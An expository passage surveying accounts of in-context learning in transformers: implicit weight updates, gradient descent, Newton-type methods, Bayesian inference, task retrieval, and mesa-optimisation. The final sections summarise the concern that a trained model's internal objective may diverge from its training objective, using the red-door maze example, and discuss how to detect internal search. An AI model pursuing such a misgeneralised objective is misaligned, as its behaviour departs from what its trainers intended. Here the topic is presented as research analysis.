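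The result is an exact identity. It extends to a whole stack of layers if we also change a bias in each, and it holds for any prompt and any weights, even random ones, as long as $a$ is never zero. In a ten-layer transformer, the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extended the identity to the designs of current language models. They asked Gemma 3 for a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of an annoyed robot, then removed the prompt and recalculated the weight changes for every token. In 32-bit arithmetic, the changed model produced the same tokens as the original. In 16-bit arithmetic, only 87.5% of the tokens matched, but a more stable formula raised this to 100%. Since the theorem guarantees a match, these experiments test the accuracy of the arithmetic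 rather than a theory of learning.

Saying that the model learns by updating its weights is an interpretation. The computer never calculates $\Delta W$, and Goldwaser and colleagues note that infinitely many other weight changes would have the same effect. They state that the identity doesn't show that a transformer runs this learning algorithm.

$\Delta W$ grows as tokens are added to the context, and Dherin and colleagues also write this growth in the form of gradient descent. They acknowledge that any sequence of updates has this form if each step can have its own loss, which is the same freedom that allowed momentum to count as a learner. For linear attention with suitable weights, the loss becomes the ordinary squared error, and the whole context has the same effect as the single gradient step above.

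The evidence for softmax attention comes from an experiment. In a transformer trained on regression, the implied weight changes and ordinary fine-tuning lowered the error in similar ways and pointed in similar directions. When a recurrent network replaced attention, the changes never settled as the context grew. The identity holds for recurrent networks too, even though they tend to be poor at in-context learning. It guarantees only that the weight changes exist, so good in-context learning must depend on how those changes behave.

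### The case against gradient descent in language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that researchers have confused the claim that some weights make a transformer perform gradient descent with the claim that models trained on ordinary text do so. The regression experiments support only the first claim, because they used transformers trained only on lists of examples followed by a query.

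They also argue that more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices would be zero at the size of the language model LLaMA-7B, while LLaMA's real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This is weak evidence, because the same computation in rotated coordinates would have few zeros.

A better argument is that gradient descent on a whole set of examples ignores their order, but LLaMA's predictions depend on it, and do so more strongly than the results of fine-tuning on one example at a time do. The effect persists in newer models. *Order Matters* (2025) tested models with up to 27 billion parameters, as well as GPT-5-nano, and found an average sensitivity of 0.0197 to the order of the examples and 0.0225 to the choice of examples.

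In a language model, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. This rules out an exact match with full-batch gradient descent, but not a close one. With the examples $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 3)$, a query of 3, and a step of 0.1, two layers of the construction predict 3.6 if every example can attend to every other, the same as after two gradient steps. If each example attends only to itself and earlier ones, the prediction is 3.78, or 3.84 with the examples in reverse order.

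Shen and colleagues also compared in-context learning directly with fine-tuning. They gave LLaMA-7B one to eight examples of four text-classification tasks, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned either the whole model or only the value matrix of one layer, for 200 passes over the examples. In-context learning was usually more accurate. Reordering the examples in the prompt also changed the model's ten most likely next tokens less than switching to fine-tuning did. On news classification, fine-tuning had an accuracy of 0.42 with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 0.69.

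This is strong evidence that a prompt does not act like ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. It is weaker evidence against gradient descent on some small model hidden in the activations, which could run for only a few steps per prompt. Shen and colleagues say they could not test every part of LLaMA that might serve as this small model.

Later work also finds differences between in-context learning and fine-tuning. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), models had to learn the patterns of artificial languages, and fine-tuning usually did better on new strings from the same language. Prompts may do better on news classification because the model already knows the task from training. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) trains models so that a gradient update has the effect of a prompt, which would be unnecessary if the two already had the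 same effect.

### Faster methods than gradient descent

Even in regression, plain gradient descent may be the wrong description of deep transformers. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, propose a version of Newton's method that repeatedly improves an estimate of a matrix inverse. In the example with $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, the inverse is just the number $1/5$, and an estimate $M$ of it improves by

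$$M \leftarrow 2M - 5M^2.$$

The prediction for the query is $30M$. If $M$ starts at 0.1, Newton's method gives predictions of 3, 4.5, 5.63 and 5.98, while gradient descent with a step of 0.1 gives 3, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.63. Each step of gradient descent halves the error, whereas each step of Newton's method squares the error as a fraction of the correct value.

Fu and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers on regression, then trained a separate readout for each layer to get its predictions. Each middle layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations, and some made as much as hundreds of gradient descent steps. The transformers also performed well on data that varied much more in some directions than in others, which slows gradient descent. Matching predictions doesn't prove that the algorithms match, though. Fu and colleagues mention later work in which a variant of gradient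 descent mimics Newton's method, so the gradient descent and Newton accounts overlap.

Reading an algorithm from the weights is better evidence. Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, trained a transformer with linear attention to fill in missing blocks of matrices. They wrote out the trained model's calculation algebraically and found the same update rule in three settings. They also proved that the rule converges as fast as a second-order method when it uses all the data.

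*Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026) studies a transformer that generates a series of estimates before its final answer. The researchers first trained it to imitate gradient descent and then trained it on the correct regression weights. After the second stage, its estimates approximated those of the momentum method, which it had never been shown.

### Bayesian inference

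A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each possible task and adjusts these probabilities as examples arrive. Its predictions can match those of gradient descent. Suppose the slope $w$ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outputs have noise of variance 1. After the examples $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, the average slope is $10/(5 + 1) \approx 1.67$, so the learner predicts 5 for the query. One gradient step of size $1/6$ gives the same prediction. The methods differ on other prompts. After $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 6)$, the Bayesian learner predicts 5.45, but the gradient step gives 10.

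*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) splits a model's error into its distance from the best Bayesian predictor and the remaining uncertainty about the task, which shrinks as the prompt gets longer. With squared error, any predictor's error can be split this way, so the split alone doesn't make a model Bayesian. The distance also has to be small, and the paper proves upper bounds on it.

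Language models behave like Bayesian learners on only some tests. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found that models updated their estimates of a coin's bias roughly as Bayes' rule requires, though from poor starting assumptions. A stricter test checks whether a model's future estimates average out to its current one, as a Bayesian learner's must. If the learner gives heads a 60% chance now, its future estimates must average 60%, weighted by how likely it thinks each result is. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which language models broke this rule on several simple tasks. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested a wider range of problems and concluded that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update in context. Bayesian inference therefore seems better as a standard for in-context learning than as a description of how language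 models do it.

### Retrieving a known task

The examples may also just determine which of its existing abilities the model uses. The best evidence comes from function vectors, which *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) explains. Researchers identify the attention heads that most affect performance on a task and combine those heads' activations on a few examples into a single vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations can make it perform the task on a prompt with no examples.

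Retrieval can't be the whole explanation. Dherin and colleagues cite a study in which randomising the examples' labels hardly reduced performance, as expected from retrieval. But they also cite later work in which larger models learned from switched labels.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) show in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* that one design can learn either method. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences in which each item was one of ten states. They generated each sequence from one of $K$ tables that gave the chance of moving from any state to any other. To find out how a trained model worked, they replaced the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average value and measured how much the predictions changed.

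When $K$ was small, the second attention layer pooled information from the whole sequence into a vector that identified the table, and the later part of the network supplied the memorised probabilities. These models failed on sequences from new tables. When $K$ was large, the models used an induction head, which looks back through the sequence, so they also worked on new tables. At intermediate values of $K$, models first learned the general method and later switched to memorised tables. The mechanism therefore depends on how varied the training data is and how long training lasts.

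Even an induction head can be described either as a lookup or as gradient descent. Suppose we encode the states so that the product of two states is 1 if they are the same and 0 otherwise. The linear attention sum then counts what followed each earlier occurrence of the current state, and the same sum is also one gradient step from zero on a squared loss. Von Oswald and colleagues likewise suggest that induction heads may be a special case of gradient descent.

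### When a trained network contains an optimiser

Von Oswald and colleagues call their trained transformers "mesa-optimizers". The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines an optimiser broadly, as any system that searches internally through a set of possibilities for ones that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that fits this definition.

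Hubinger and colleagues are concerned that a mesa-optimiser's objective may differ from the one used in training. For example, an agent trained in mazes where every door is red might learn to look for doors or to look for red things. It would behave the same way in either case until someone put it in a maze with blue doors.

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by its structure, whereas Flint defines an optimising system by its behaviour. Flint counts a growing tree as an optimising system, but Hubinger and colleagues say that plants merely follow rules that evolution selected. They also point out that anything, even a bottle cap, can be described as having the objective of behaving as it does. However, they admit that it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective.

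A single linear attention layer hardly fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser, because it calculates one answer without comparing it with anything. A stack of layers fits better, since the numbers left in the example tokens measure the remaining error and each layer reduces them. No layer computes the loss itself, but the square-root program doesn't need to either, and Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimisers. It seems reasonable to count a gradient as a representation of the objective.

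*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) proposes that transformers trained to predict the next token build a small model of each sequence and improve it by gradient descent. The objective would be to fit the text so far, which is much narrower than the objectives about outcomes in the world that worry Hubinger and colleagues.

Disturbing the activations can distinguish algorithms that give identical answers. In the stacked construction with a step of 0.1, the prediction after one layer is 3. If we overwrite it with 10, the later layers still add 1.5, 0.75 and so on, and the prediction approaches 13 instead of 6. The correct answer to the query is unknown, so no layer computes the error in that prediction or corrects it. A program that stored $w$ and recalculated its errors from the original examples would return to 6. The construction reproduces the steps of gradient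 descent but lacks the recovery from disturbances that Flint's definition requires.

To show that a language model contains an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, researchers would need to find activations that represent candidate answers and others that score them. Changing the scoring should then change which answer the model gives. Replacing a retrieved task vector, by contrast, would switch the task without any search. Gibson and colleagues traced circuits in enough detail for such a test, but in a two-layer network. The studies of language models described here compare outputs, rewrite the context as weights or add task vectors, and none identifies a search.
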